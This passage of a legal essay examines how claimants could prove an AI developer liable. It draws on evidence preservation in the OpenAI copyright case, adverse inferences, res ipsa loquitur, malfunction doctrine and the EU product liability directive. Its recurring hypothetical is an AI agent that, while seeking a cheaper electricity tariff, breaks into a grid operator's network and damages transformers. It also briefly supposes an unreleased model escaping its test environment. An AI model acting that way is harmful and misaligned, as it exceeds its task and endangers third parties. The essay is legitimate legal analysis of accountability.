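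The publishers had asked for 120 million logs and accepted a sample of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI removed users' identities from the sample, then proposed to search it for relevant conversations instead of handing it all over. Wang rejected this and wrote that she could think of two explanations for OpenAI's change of position, neither of them good for the company. OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and a clearer version followed in January 2026, the same month Stein affirmed Wang's orders. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and put off deciding on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

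In a fuller motion for sanctions filed on 9 July 2026, the publishers allege that OpenAI concealed for two years that it could search its logs and training data for their articles, and had already done so. They also allege that OpenAI let logs disappear from the agreed sample and substituted others. They put the substitutions at 10 per cent of the sample, but the figures they give, just over a million deleted logs and 731,402 lost to a "processing error", add up to about 9 per cent.

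The News Plaintiffs want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying, and to tell the jury that it must accept this finding. They rely first on Rule 37(b), under which they don't have to prove intent if OpenAI disobeyed an order. Intent would be harder to prove for the earlier deletions, because a company might delete chats out of habit or because its users asked, whether or not the chats contained newspaper articles.

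OpenAI denies obstructing anything. It calls the sanctions request an "end run around proving their case" in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* presents the dispute as a defence of users' privacy, says the company complied with the order to produce the logs, and accuses the *Times* of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. In late November 2026 that page listed no ruling on sanctions. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the main copyright question was also undecided at the start of that month.

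The power company should move quickly. According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT logs in searchable form for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. If the developer in the grid case does the same and the power company needs six weeks to work out whose model attacked it, the logs may be gone before its first letter arrives. Whether the developer broke any duty would then depend on when it should have expected a claim. An alert from its own monitoring on the night of the break-in would probably have given it enough warning to save the logs, but without one the loss might be lawful. If the logs still exist, the power company should ask for an explicit preservation order straight away, since a court can sanction a party that disobeys one under Rule 37(b).

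### When silence means bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why silence can be revealing. Suppose five developers test their safeguards and find that they block 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent of attempted break-ins respectively. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each developer's safeguards block the average, 70 per cent. The developers at 90 and 80 therefore gain by publishing their results. The remaining three average 60, so the developer at 70 publishes too. The last two average 55, so the developer at 60 also publishes. Only the worst developer has any reason to stay silent, so customers can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

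This works only if customers know that every developer has a result, can check what it publishes, and can assume that publishing does it no harm. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is harmful to a company, it may stay silent even if its result isn't the worst. Suppose publishing harms a developer as much as losing 12 points on the same scale, perhaps because the tests contain trade secrets or explain how to attack a power grid. The developer at 90 still publishes, and so does the one at 80 once the silent developers' average has fallen to 65. But the developer at 70 would gain only 10 points by publishing, so it stays silent with the two below it. A court that assumed all three had the worst result would be right only about the lowest scorer.

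In a 1985 model, Ronald Dye relaxed a different assumption by supposing that some companies have nothing to disclose. Companies with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for companies with no results. A developer with a damning test result could conceal it in the same way, by claiming that it never ran the test.

Innocent reasons for secrecy can greatly change what withheld records suggest about a developer. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 developers are careless, and 180 of these (60 per cent) withhold their test records. The table shows the probability that a developer that withholds its records is careless.

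| Share of the 700 careful developers that withhold | Careful developers withholding | Careless developers withholding | Chance that a withholding developer is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 180 | 84% |
| 25% | 175 | 180 | 51% |
| 50% | 350 | 180 | 34% |

The missing records are strong evidence of carelessness in the first row, but in the last row they barely change the probability from its initial 30 per cent. The inference meets the "more likely than not" standard only if fewer than about 26 per cent of careful developers would withhold their records.

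A judge can influence that percentage. If the developer may show its tests to a neutral expert in a secure room, trade secrets and security become poor reasons for withholding them, and fewer careful developers will refuse. A refusal is then stronger evidence of carelessness, so a judge should offer reasonable protection before drawing an inference from silence. By the same logic, a judge should infer little from a developer's refusal to hand over its model's weights, because careful and careless developers would guard them equally closely.

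Ordinary people may not be suspicious enough when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran an experiment in which one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and decided whether to reveal it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player could not lie and earned more when the guess was higher. Players tended to hide low numbers, yet guesses about hidden numbers were too high on average. This gives some support for explicitly instructing jurors on adverse inferences, although a guessing game is very different from a trial in which lawyers spend days on the missing files.

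Few juries hear the instruction. Emery Lee of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, studied civil cases filed in 19 districts in 2007 and 2008. Parties asked for sanctions over destroyed evidence in 209 of nearly 132,000 cases, about one in 630, and judges granted a minority of the requests. Dan Willoughby and colleagues found a much higher success rate in 2010, with sanctions in 230 of 401 federal cases about electronic evidence, but they worked from written opinions, which judges are more likely to produce for serious disputes. Both studies predate the intent requirement, so the instruction is probably rarer now where courts follow the rule, though the threat of it may still affect settlements.

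### Records that nobody made

The duty to preserve covers only records that exist, so a company can protect itself by making fewer of them. For years, messages in Google's internal chat tool disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on, and Google left that choice to staff even during litigation. In 2023 the judge in Epic Games' antitrust case against Google told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt the company, and Epic won. In 2024 the judge in the government's case about Google's search business criticised how far the company had gone to avoid a paper trail but imposed no sanction.

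A company that plans ahead can avoid even the instruction that Google faced. After the Actos verdict, Folger Levin asked whether companies would write narrower litigation holds, since Takeda's broad 2002 hold had become evidence against it. A company can get similar protection by testing less. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall describe four ways AI companies could obstruct the study of risk, including influencing which research is done, with precedents in the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. One of their policy options is to require companies to carry out experiments.

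A legislature can respond by imposing a duty to create and keep specified records before anything goes wrong. For the grid break-in, the useful records would be the exact model version and its safeguard settings, the agent's commands with their times, the safety tests in enough detail to repeat them, and the release decision with the names of those who approved it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so keeping a version should cost very little compared with training it. Chat logs are a harder case because they contain details of people's private lives. For logs, a statute could limit the duty to the commands that an agent sends to other people's systems, and require a court order before anyone reads them.

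Existing laws show that a duty to keep records can easily fail to preserve the evidence a claimant needs. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but California gives owners three years to sue over damaged property. An agent sold to find cheaper electricity contracts would probably not count as high-risk either, even if it later disrupted the grid. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was closer to what the power company needs, because it would have made large developers keep details of their safety tests for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterward. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that rewrote much of it.

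A record-keeping duty also makes a missing record more informative. If every careful developer keeps its test records because the law requires it, few careful developers will be unable to produce them, and the court's situation will be closer to the first row of the table than the last. But the legislature has to specify what follows from a breach. Under the committee's note to Rule 37(e), a duty to keep records for another purpose does not automatically create a duty to keep them for a lawsuit. As Allman (2024) explains, the rule is meant to be a single standard for lost electronic data, and the note says courts cannot use state law to get around it.

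A state that wants a missing test record to count against a developer in federal court should probably write that consequence into the law that defines the claim. That law could require courts to presume carelessness if the developer cannot produce a test record required by statute, much as EU law presumes a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence. The presumption would change what the plaintiff has to prove, and the plaintiff would not need to show why the record disappeared.

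Record-keeping cannot supply facts that nobody has ever known, but it can preserve the old model version for reruns.

### Adverse facts available in trade cases

US trade law allows an adverse inference that does not depend on intent. When the Department of Commerce investigates whether foreign companies are selling goods in the United States at unfairly low prices, much of the evidence is in the companies' accounts abroad, so it sends them questionnaires. If a company withholds information, misses a deadline or gives answers that the department cannot verify, the department fills the gap with other "facts available", such as figures from the American industry's complaint. If the company has also failed to cooperate "to the best of its ability", the department may choose facts that count against it, which lawyers call adverse facts available. This usually leads to a higher import duty.

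In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), a federal appeal court held that a company must do the most it can to answer. The standard allows for honest mistakes but does not excuse carelessness or inadequate record-keeping. A company can pay more because its records were poor, even if it never meant to hide anything. A developer that could not answer questions about its own safety tests would fare much worse under this standard than under Rule 37(e).

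Courts at first limited how harsh the inference could be. In a 2000 case about the Italian pasta maker De Cecco, the same appeal court held that the duty should be a reasonable estimate of the company's true rate, plus an amount to encourage cooperation. Congress loosened this limit in 2015 by no longer requiring the department to estimate what the rate would have been if the company had cooperated. That year, the civil courts made adverse inferences about electronic data harder to obtain.

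The department usually has a figure to fall back on, as the jury in *Armory* had the best stones that would fit, and it can revise the duty in later reviews. A $200 million judgment for carelessness is much harder to revise, and no industry complaint contains an answer about how a safeguard performed. The trade approach would suit an AI regulator better than a jury. If a developer failed to answer questions about whether its model could break into power networks, the regulator could assume the model could and require matching safeguards until the developer supplied reliable tests, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

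## Presuming a defect from how the system behaved

Joseph Byrne was walking past a flour dealer's premises in Liverpool when a barrel fell from an upper window and hit him. He could not say what anyone in the building had done wrong. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), an English court held that he didn't have to, because barrels do not fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, and that the dealer had to show otherwise. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

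Res ipsa depends only on the accident, so the power company could rely on it even if the developer had kept and handed over every log, whereas an adverse inference requires a missing record.

### An accident as evidence of carelessness

Res ipsa traditionally has three conditions. The accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without carelessness, something under the defendant's exclusive control must have caused it, and the claimant must not have contributed to it. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, drops the separate condition of exclusive control. Under its version, a jury may infer carelessness if the accident is of a type ordinarily caused by carelessness in a certain class of people, and the defendant is the relevant member of that class.

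In most states the jury may decline to draw the inference. California's Evidence Code instead treats res ipsa as a Thayer presumption, so the developer must offer some evidence that it took care.

*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is the best-known case about several defendants who alone know what happened. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix out at a California hospital and woke with a sharp pain near his shoulder, which developed into partial paralysis. He had been unconscious, so he could not tell which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, or how. The state's Supreme Court held that everyone who had controlled his body, or the equipment that might have injured it, had to explain what they had done. At the retrial, those who had treated him testified that they had seen nothing go wrong. The judge found against them anyway, and an appeal court agreed.

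The power company might want to use *Ybarra* against the developer, the deployer and whoever wrote the software connecting the model to the internet, since each of them can blame the other two. But the doctors and nurses in *Ybarra* had jointly taken charge of a helpless patient, and courts have been reluctant to apply the rule to defendants who had no such relationship with the injured person. The rule is also hard on a defendant that did nothing wrong but has no evidence to explain its conduct, such as a blameless deployer that kept no records.

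### A defect nobody has to identify

Product law has its own version of res ipsa, the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer that a product was defective without proof of what the defect was. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability sets two conditions. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and in the particular case it must not have been solely the result of something else. The commentary gives the example of a nearly new blender that shatters while its owner is making a milkshake. The owner doesn't have to find the flaw in the glass. (The EU's new product liability directive has a similar trigger, an "obvious malfunction".)

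Claimants usually meet the second condition by eliminating the ordinary explanations, such as misuse or wear. Raymond, in *Malfunction theory as a triple threat for the defense*, complains that courts have used the doctrine to relax, or even excuse, proof of both defect and causation, though that is the doctrine's purpose.

The blender had a manufacturing defect, a fault in that one blender only. Every copy of a model version is the same, so if the safeguard in the grid case was faulty, it was probably faulty in all of them. The power company therefore has to show that the design was defective, which in many states means proving that the maker could have used a reasonable, safer design. The company that trained a frontier model holds most of the evidence about alternative designs.

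The California Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader when its load began to shift. He jumped off, and falling timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising legs and a roll bar, among other things. The court held that a claimant can prove a design defective by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

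The second way shifts the burden of persuasion to the maker. The court reasoned that the cost and feasibility of other designs are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". The parents in *Schaffer* later made the same argument with little success, but they had a right to see the school's records.

Under *Barker*, the claimant must still prove causation, which may be the hardest part of the power company's case. The company would have to show that the safeguard's design let the agent through, which could take the reruns on the developer's equipment. Only a few other states have adopted the *Barker* rule. California itself narrowed the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to products that people have some basis to judge from everyday experience. Jurors have no everyday experience of how a safeguard filters commands, though most would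 probably expect an agent looking for a cheaper tariff to leave the grid alone.

### Toyota and the fault that nobody could reproduce

During the 2000s, some Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats and sticking pedals, and argued in many cases that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. NASA engineers examined the electronics for the US government and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause. If the software had failed, it had left no record, and nobody could reproduce a particular crash.

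Ida St. John was 83 when her 2005 Camry crashed in Georgia in April 2009. She testified that the car sped up when she took her foot off the brake, and that braking again did not stop it. *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013), an order in her case, describes software expert Michael Barr's theory that a task in the car's software could stop running and leave the throttle unresponsive to the driver. Toyota asked Judge James Selna to end the case, arguing that her side could not identify a specific defect and show that it had caused the crash.

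Selna refused in October 2013. According to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013), he held that Georgia law did not require her to identify one precise defect when the evidence showed a malfunction and the car could not record its own failures. He let the design and inadequate-warning claims go to trial but dismissed the negligence claim. He had tentatively taken a similar view in 2010, when owners sued over lost resale value, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Keeps Bulk of Toyota Consumer Suit Intact* (2010).

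Selna was stricter about the one bug that her side did name. Barr had added a second theory in a later report, that a bug could open the throttle without any input from the driver. Selna excluded the testimony about it because nobody had tested for the bug, although somebody could have. So a claimant may be able to leave the fault unidentified, but if it names a fault that an expert could test for, it should have the test done. The power company would be wise to allege that the safeguard failed, and to say why only if reruns support the explanation.

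Two juries reached different verdicts on Toyota that same month. In the first test trial in California's state courts, jurors heard ten weeks of evidence, cleared Toyota and awarded $10 million against another defendant, Olga Bello, according to Bowman and Brooke's *Landmark Trial for Toyota Concludes* (2013). Two weeks later an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a 2007 crash that injured Jean Bookout and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. International Business Times' *Oklahoma Jury Finds Toyota Liable For Sudden Acceleration Fault* describes this as the first time a jury had accepted that faulty electronics made a Toyota speed up. Toyota settled within hours, before the jurors could consider punitive damages.

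Unlike most drivers, Bookout had physical evidence suggesting she had tried hard to stop, and her lawyers had experts who had read the source code. She had pulled the parking brake, and Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout* reports that one rear tyre left a skid mark 100 feet long. Barr (2013), in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, writes that he had led seven engineers in reviewing the code since January 2012, on behalf of many claimants at once. Nobody can be sure what persuaded the jury, but a single driver could hardly have paid for that work. A malfunction rule gets a claimant's case to a jury, but she may still need evidence from the source code to win.

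A modern AI agent, unlike a 2005 Camry, can record nearly everything it does. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) argues that detailed logs make res ipsa especially useful for robots, because a court can use them to infer who was at fault in an accident without anyone finding the faulty line of code. This is true when the claimant can get the logs. Access to logs also removes part of Selna's reason for leniency, because the car in his case could not record its failures. A court may expect more from a power company that could have had the agent's logs and didn't ask for them, but it would be strange to be less lenient toward the company because a developer had deleted them.

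### One faulty series

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Boston Scientific* (2015). A manufacturer had found that a seal in some of its pacemakers might decay and drain the battery early, and that a switch in some of its defibrillators might stick. Surgeons replaced the devices, and two German health insurers sued for the cost. The Court held that the insurers did not need to show that their own patients' devices had been faulty, which they could not do. If products in the same series have a potential defect, a court may treat each one as defective, at least when patients' lives depend on them.

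This reasoning suits AI models rather well because all copies of a model version have identical weights, whereas pacemakers from the same series may differ, and perhaps only a few have the bad seal. If the same version had broken into three other companies' networks, the power company would have good evidence that the version was defective, even without logs of the break-in at its own network. The developer would reply that the weights are only part of the system, and that the agents in the other cases had different instructions and tools. The power company would still have to prove that the defect burnt out its transformers.

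*Boston Scientific* is also one of the few product cases about a harm that had not yet happened. The Court allowed the insurers to recover the cost of replacing a device that had not failed, if replacement was necessary to remove the danger. This does not mean a grid operator could recover what it spends on protecting itself from a model that has attacked other grids, because surgery is a bodily injury, while new firewalls are a purely economic loss.

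### Two proposals for AI

The malfunction doctrine and *Barker* both belong to product liability law, which may not cover every AI model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence. A claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way would meet the burden of production on breach. The jury could then find the developer careless without expert testimony on what it should have done differently.

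Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a human agent would and does something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or by third parties. In both cases, the reason for the inference is that a developer whose model does something this bad either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

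One practical argument for the proposal is that expert witnesses may be hard to find. A power company might obtain every document it asked for and still find nobody to explain them to a jury. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to, and Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that many former employees still have money in these companies. Independent testers depend on the developers for access to their models. Under the proposal, the power company could get its case to the jury without an expert to explain the documents.

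In its basic form, the doctrine gives the power company a permissive inference, so an unsympathetic jury could still find for the developer. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, which has the same effect as a Morgan presumption: the judge tells jurors to find for the claimant unless the developer proves that it took reasonable care. This stops short of strict liability, which Ramakrishnan opposes, because a developer that proves it took reasonable care avoids liability.

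If claimants can win without proving what the developer did wrong, they have less reason to investigate and publicise it. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback but doubts that it is large, since evidence of bad conduct still increases the damages. The early suits over chatbots and suicide lend this some support. Adam Raine's family allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week in order to release a model one day before Google's. They had strong reason to plead this even if proof of a malfunction would have been enough to reach a jury.

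*Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (Hiller and Sewell, 2025) proposes a presumption that does not require an accident. When someone uses an opaque, advanced AI system to make consequential decisions about individuals, the court would presume a malfunction, such as bias, and the developer or vendor could rebut the presumption. Hiller and Sewell reason that the duty to explain a system should fall on those best able to explain it. They apply the presumption to claims of disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral hiring practice disadvantages a protected group.

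This presumption depends on the type of system and its use, whereas Ramakrishnan's doctrine depends on what the model did. Practically every frontier model is opaque, so whether the presumption applies depends mostly on the words "consequential decisions". The power company would not meet that requirement, because nobody was using the agent to decide anything about an individual.

A legislature could extend the presumption to agents that can reach critical infrastructure, but it would have to consider carefully what evidence should rebut it. A vendor of hiring software can answer a charge of bias with figures on whom the software accepted and rejected. But even a careful developer may be unable to explain why its agent attacked a power grid. If rebuttal required that explanation, the presumption could be conclusive in practice.

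### Applying the conditions to the break-in

Whether the break-in was of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen without a defect depends on how one describes it. AI agents make mistakes all the time, so "an agent did something its user did not want" is weak evidence of a defect. "An agent that was looking for an electricity tariff broke into a grid operator's network and changed the settings on its equipment" is much stronger evidence. With Ramakrishnan's first definition, the judge knows which description to use. Breaking into a network and damaging equipment is a crime when a person does it on purpose, so the power company would have shown a malfunction under that definition.

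The presumption would still have to account for the possibility that somebody told the agent to act as it did. An agent that attacks a power grid on a saboteur's orders also behaves as a criminal would, but the developer's failure, if there was one, would be a failure to prevent misuse.

The developer's control depends on how it released the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer continues to choose the version and the safeguards. It therefore has more control than a blender company has over a blender it has sold, which the buyer may have damaged. But the deployer chose the task, the tools and perhaps some of the standing instructions, so the developer's control was not exclusive in the traditional sense. If the developer published the weights and the deployer ran its own copy, the deployer could have removed the safeguards, and the inference against the developer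 would be weak. Ramakrishnan thinks control does comparatively little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones, and so prefers the newer version of res ipsa.

Under section 3, it does not matter if the deployer's odd instructions contributed to the break-in, as long as they were not the only cause. But the developer may be the only one who still has a copy of those instructions. A legislature could therefore require the power company to prove that the agent ran on the developer's model and carried out the break-in, and require the developer to prove misuse. The developer would then have a strong reason to produce the instructions if they were malicious.

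### When a careful developer's model fails

The most serious objection to this presumption is that models sometimes fail even when their developers take every reasonable care. If a careful developer's agents break into somebody's system once in every ten million tasks, and they carry out a billion tasks a month, they will cause a hundred break-ins a month. Each of the hundred claimants could truthfully say that such break-ins hardly ever happen, even though the developer was not careless.

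The rarity of an accident does not make it evidence of carelessness. What counts is how much more often it happens to careless developers, which is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Suppose that a fifth of developers are careless, so the prior odds are 1/4. If their agents break in ten times as often as careful developers' agents, a break-in raises the odds to 10/4, a probability of about 71 per cent. If they break in only three times as often, the odds are 3/4 and the probability is about 43 per cent, which is not enough. (The numbers are invented, and no court is likely to have real ones.)

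Res ipsa and the malfunction doctrine leave this calculation implicit in the word "ordinarily", so much depends on the judge. *Clinical Negligence in an Age of Machine Learning* suggests that res ipsa may be well suited to errors by medical AI, but calls it mainly a discretionary tool that could still leave some patients without a remedy. Both doctrines are especially hard to apply to known risks. FDLI's *Black v. DJO Global, Inc* (2022) describes a patient with a second-degree burn from a medical device who relied on the malfunction doctrine without an expert, although the label already warned of burns. If devices without defects also sometimes burn people, a burn is weak evidence that this device was defective.

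*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) finds a related problem in the Restatement, which defines a malfunction as a departure from what the maker evidently intended. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate in response to certain physical triggers. If it inflates as intended and the passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. Developers tend to define an AI safeguard by the outcome, such as "do not crash", so every crash counts as a malfunction, even if no design could have prevented it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He proposes asking instead whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning.

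That works for the deployer, which can read the warning before it sets the agent to work. The power company neither chose to use the agent nor saw a warning. If warnings to customers lowered what bystanders could expect, a developer could reduce its liability to strangers by telling its customers that its agents occasionally attack them. If the court instead went by what the power company expected, which is no break-ins at all, the perfection tax would return. Geistfeld's test therefore does little to settle cases in which an agent harms an outsider, which would include most catastrophes.

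Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026), in *When the Tool Breaks*, reject the idea that an unavoidable error rate excuses the maker. They start from an April 2026 case in which a federal appeal court removed a lawyer whose AI research tool had invented quotations. The lawyer lost his fee, but the tool's vendor, Thomson Reuters, was not part of any proceeding. They argue that a vendor's choice of an error-prone design for high-stakes legal research can itself be the defect. This argument is most convincing when a more reliable tool could do the same job, such as a database that can return only real quotations. The developer of a general-purpose agent may have no such alternative.

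*Barker* seems to me the best answer to the objection, because it requires the developer to prove the failure rate. If the design caused the break-in, the developer would have to show how often its agents fail, what a safer design would have cost and what users would have lost. A careful developer with good records could win. A defence-side writer argues in CLM that opaque AI already shifts the burden to the manufacturer "practically if not legally", since the claimant can point to the harm and leave the defence to explain it. With an explicit rule, both sides would at least know what the developer has to show.

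### How courts have treated AI systems as products

The leading decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of her claims proceed. The defendants had argued that the app was a service. Conway held that it was a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not insofar as they concerned the ideas or expressions in it.

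The power company should have less difficulty with this distinction than Garcia did. Much of what allegedly harmed her son was what the chatbots wrote, and courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. The agent's commands damaged the transformers by operating equipment, not by persuading anyone. Conway also noted that Florida had already extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders, and the power company was one. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, as the defendants' constitutional defence required.

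Google was also a defendant, and Conway allowed a claim that it had made a component of the app. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it. The same argument could matter a great deal when a deployer buys an agent from a small company that runs it on a frontier developer's model, because the small company could not pay $200 million. The frontier developer might be liable if its model was itself defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in an integration that made the agent defective.

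But *Garcia* is a weak precedent. Conway was deciding whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that the allegations were true. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such intermediate wins might give claimants false hope. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury or appeal court had considered whether the app was a product. Ramakrishnan cites at least seven complaints against OpenAI from the second half of 2025 over suicides or killings, but these contain only one side's allegations.

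A favourable ruling in one of those cases would still leave a gap, because product law covers only what companies sell or distribute. If an unreleased model escaped from its developer's test environment and attacked a grid, the power company might have no product liability claim. Ramakrishnan gives this as one reason for building the malfunction doctrine into negligence, which covers what a developer does with a model even if the model is never released.

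## The European Union's presumptions for defective products and AI

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software, including software that customers use only online, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It applies to products that companies first supply or use in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original wording left products launched on 9 December under neither the old law nor the new one, but a correction closed this gap in May 2026. A directive sets out what each member state's law must achieve, so claimants will sue under 27 national versions of it.

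Liability under the directive is strict, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, which the power company would find difficult. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect.

The directive may cover a model that escapes before its release. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and the first commercial use in the EU of an unreleased product counts as putting it into service. But a developer could argue that a safety test is not commercial use, and a test in California would not be use in the EU.

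### From a plausible claim to a presumed defect

Suppose the power company is German, an American developer released its model in Germany in 2027, and the blackout stops a home ventilator, leaving the patient with brain damage. She can sue the developer, and also the company that imported the model into the EU or acts there as the developer's authorised representative. Suing that company could spare her from having to enforce a German judgment in California.

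Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. This eases the circular problem that Cen and colleagues found in American cases, because she needs to show only that the agent's commands probably caused the blackout, without first knowing what the safety tests contain. The power company's network logs would help, but Article 9 binds only the parties to the case, so she would have to get the logs under ordinary national rules.

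The judge must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can restrict who sees trade secrets. The judge can require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. For a log of several million commands, that might be an indexed timeline. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) calls these disclosure orders a significant change for countries whose courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure. Belgium's government has acknowledged that they go beyond the country's existing rules.

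Under Article 10, the court must presume that the model is defective if the developer fails to disclose what Article 9 requires. This is one of three situations that trigger the presumption. Unlike an American judge applying Rule 37(b), the court has no discretion about this, but the developer can still try to disprove the defect.

This presumption works well when a defendant withholds evidence, but less well when the evidence is missing. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a developer that deleted its logs before anyone complained can say it has none. The directive does not require defendants to create or keep records. On a literal reading, a developer that deletes everything after 30 days is in a better position than one that keeps its logs but hesitates to hand them over.

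The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of that damage. This can be hard to show for frontier AI. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them. These include broad duties to assess and reduce risk, and courts have yet to decide whether these count as product safety requirements. The patient would also need someone to read the developer's documents and explain which duty the developer had broken.

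Her best chance is the remaining trigger, an "obvious malfunction" that caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. Asking an agent to find a cheaper tariff is a highly foreseeable use, and most people would call breaking into a grid operator's network an obvious malfunction. She would not need an expert to find the fault in the safeguard. A patient harmed by medical software that set every dose 5 per cent too high would find this trigger much harder to use, because the malfunction would not be obvious.

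Even if the court presumes a defect, the patient still needs a causal link between the defect and her injury. The court must presume that link if it has "been established" that the product is defective and that the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. A safeguard that lets agents into power networks is likely to cause blackouts, and blackouts injure people who depend on electrical equipment, so she should meet the second condition. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a presumed defect counts as established, but it probably does, given how presumptions work.

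### When proof is excessively difficult

Suppose the developer discloses everything and argues that the agent did not malfunction, because the deployer's strange instructions had led it to the grid. The patient's expert wants to rerun the break-in with and without a working safeguard. Article 9 gives the patient no right to that experiment, since it covers only evidence that the developer already has. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), Denmark's draft law would let courts order new documents that compile or organise existing information, while Finland's would confine orders to the way existing evidence is presented. Neither draft would let a court order the thousands of test runs that the experiment would need.

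Article 10(4) is meant for cases like this. The court must presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. A claimant seems to face such difficulties if they would need thousands of runs on the developer's own computers, or if their claim depends on why the model acted and nobody knows.

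How much this presumption helps a claimant depends on the ordinary standard of proof, which differs between countries. A German judge must normally be convinced, without serious practical doubt, that a fact is true. If the patient's evidence makes a defect 70 per cent likely, she could lose under the ordinary German rule but win under Article 10(4). In Ireland, as in the United States, she only has to show that a defect is more likely than not, so 70 per cent is already enough. There the presumption would do little except decide ties in her favour. An American legislature that copied Article 10(4) would therefore have to define "likely" as a probability below 50 per cent, such as a substantial possibility, or the presumption would help few claimants.

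The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. The directive does not specify how much evidence that takes, but under German procedural law a party facing a statutory presumption generally has to prove the opposite. In Germany, then, these should work as Morgan presumptions, which shift the burden of persuasion. If a defect and an act by the deployer both caused the damage, the developer still owes the patient full compensation and has to recover what it can from the deployer.

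### Claimants and losses outside the directive

The power company can't bring this claim. Only natural persons (human beings) have a right to compensation, and the directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. That exclusion would cover the transformers even if an individual owned them. A householder whose freezer burnt out in the power surge could claim for it, and so could a self-employed designer who used a damaged laptop for both work and films.

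Purely economic losses are outside it too. The patient can recover lost wages because they result from her injury, but her neighbour, who lost a day's pay because the office was dark, and the factory that lost a day's sales cannot recover those losses.

A company can sue indirectly if it takes over an injured person's rights, as health insurers did in the *Boston Scientific* case about pacemakers. If the power company or its insurer compensated the patient, it might acquire her claim against the developer, along with the presumptions, but it would still recover nothing for the transformers.

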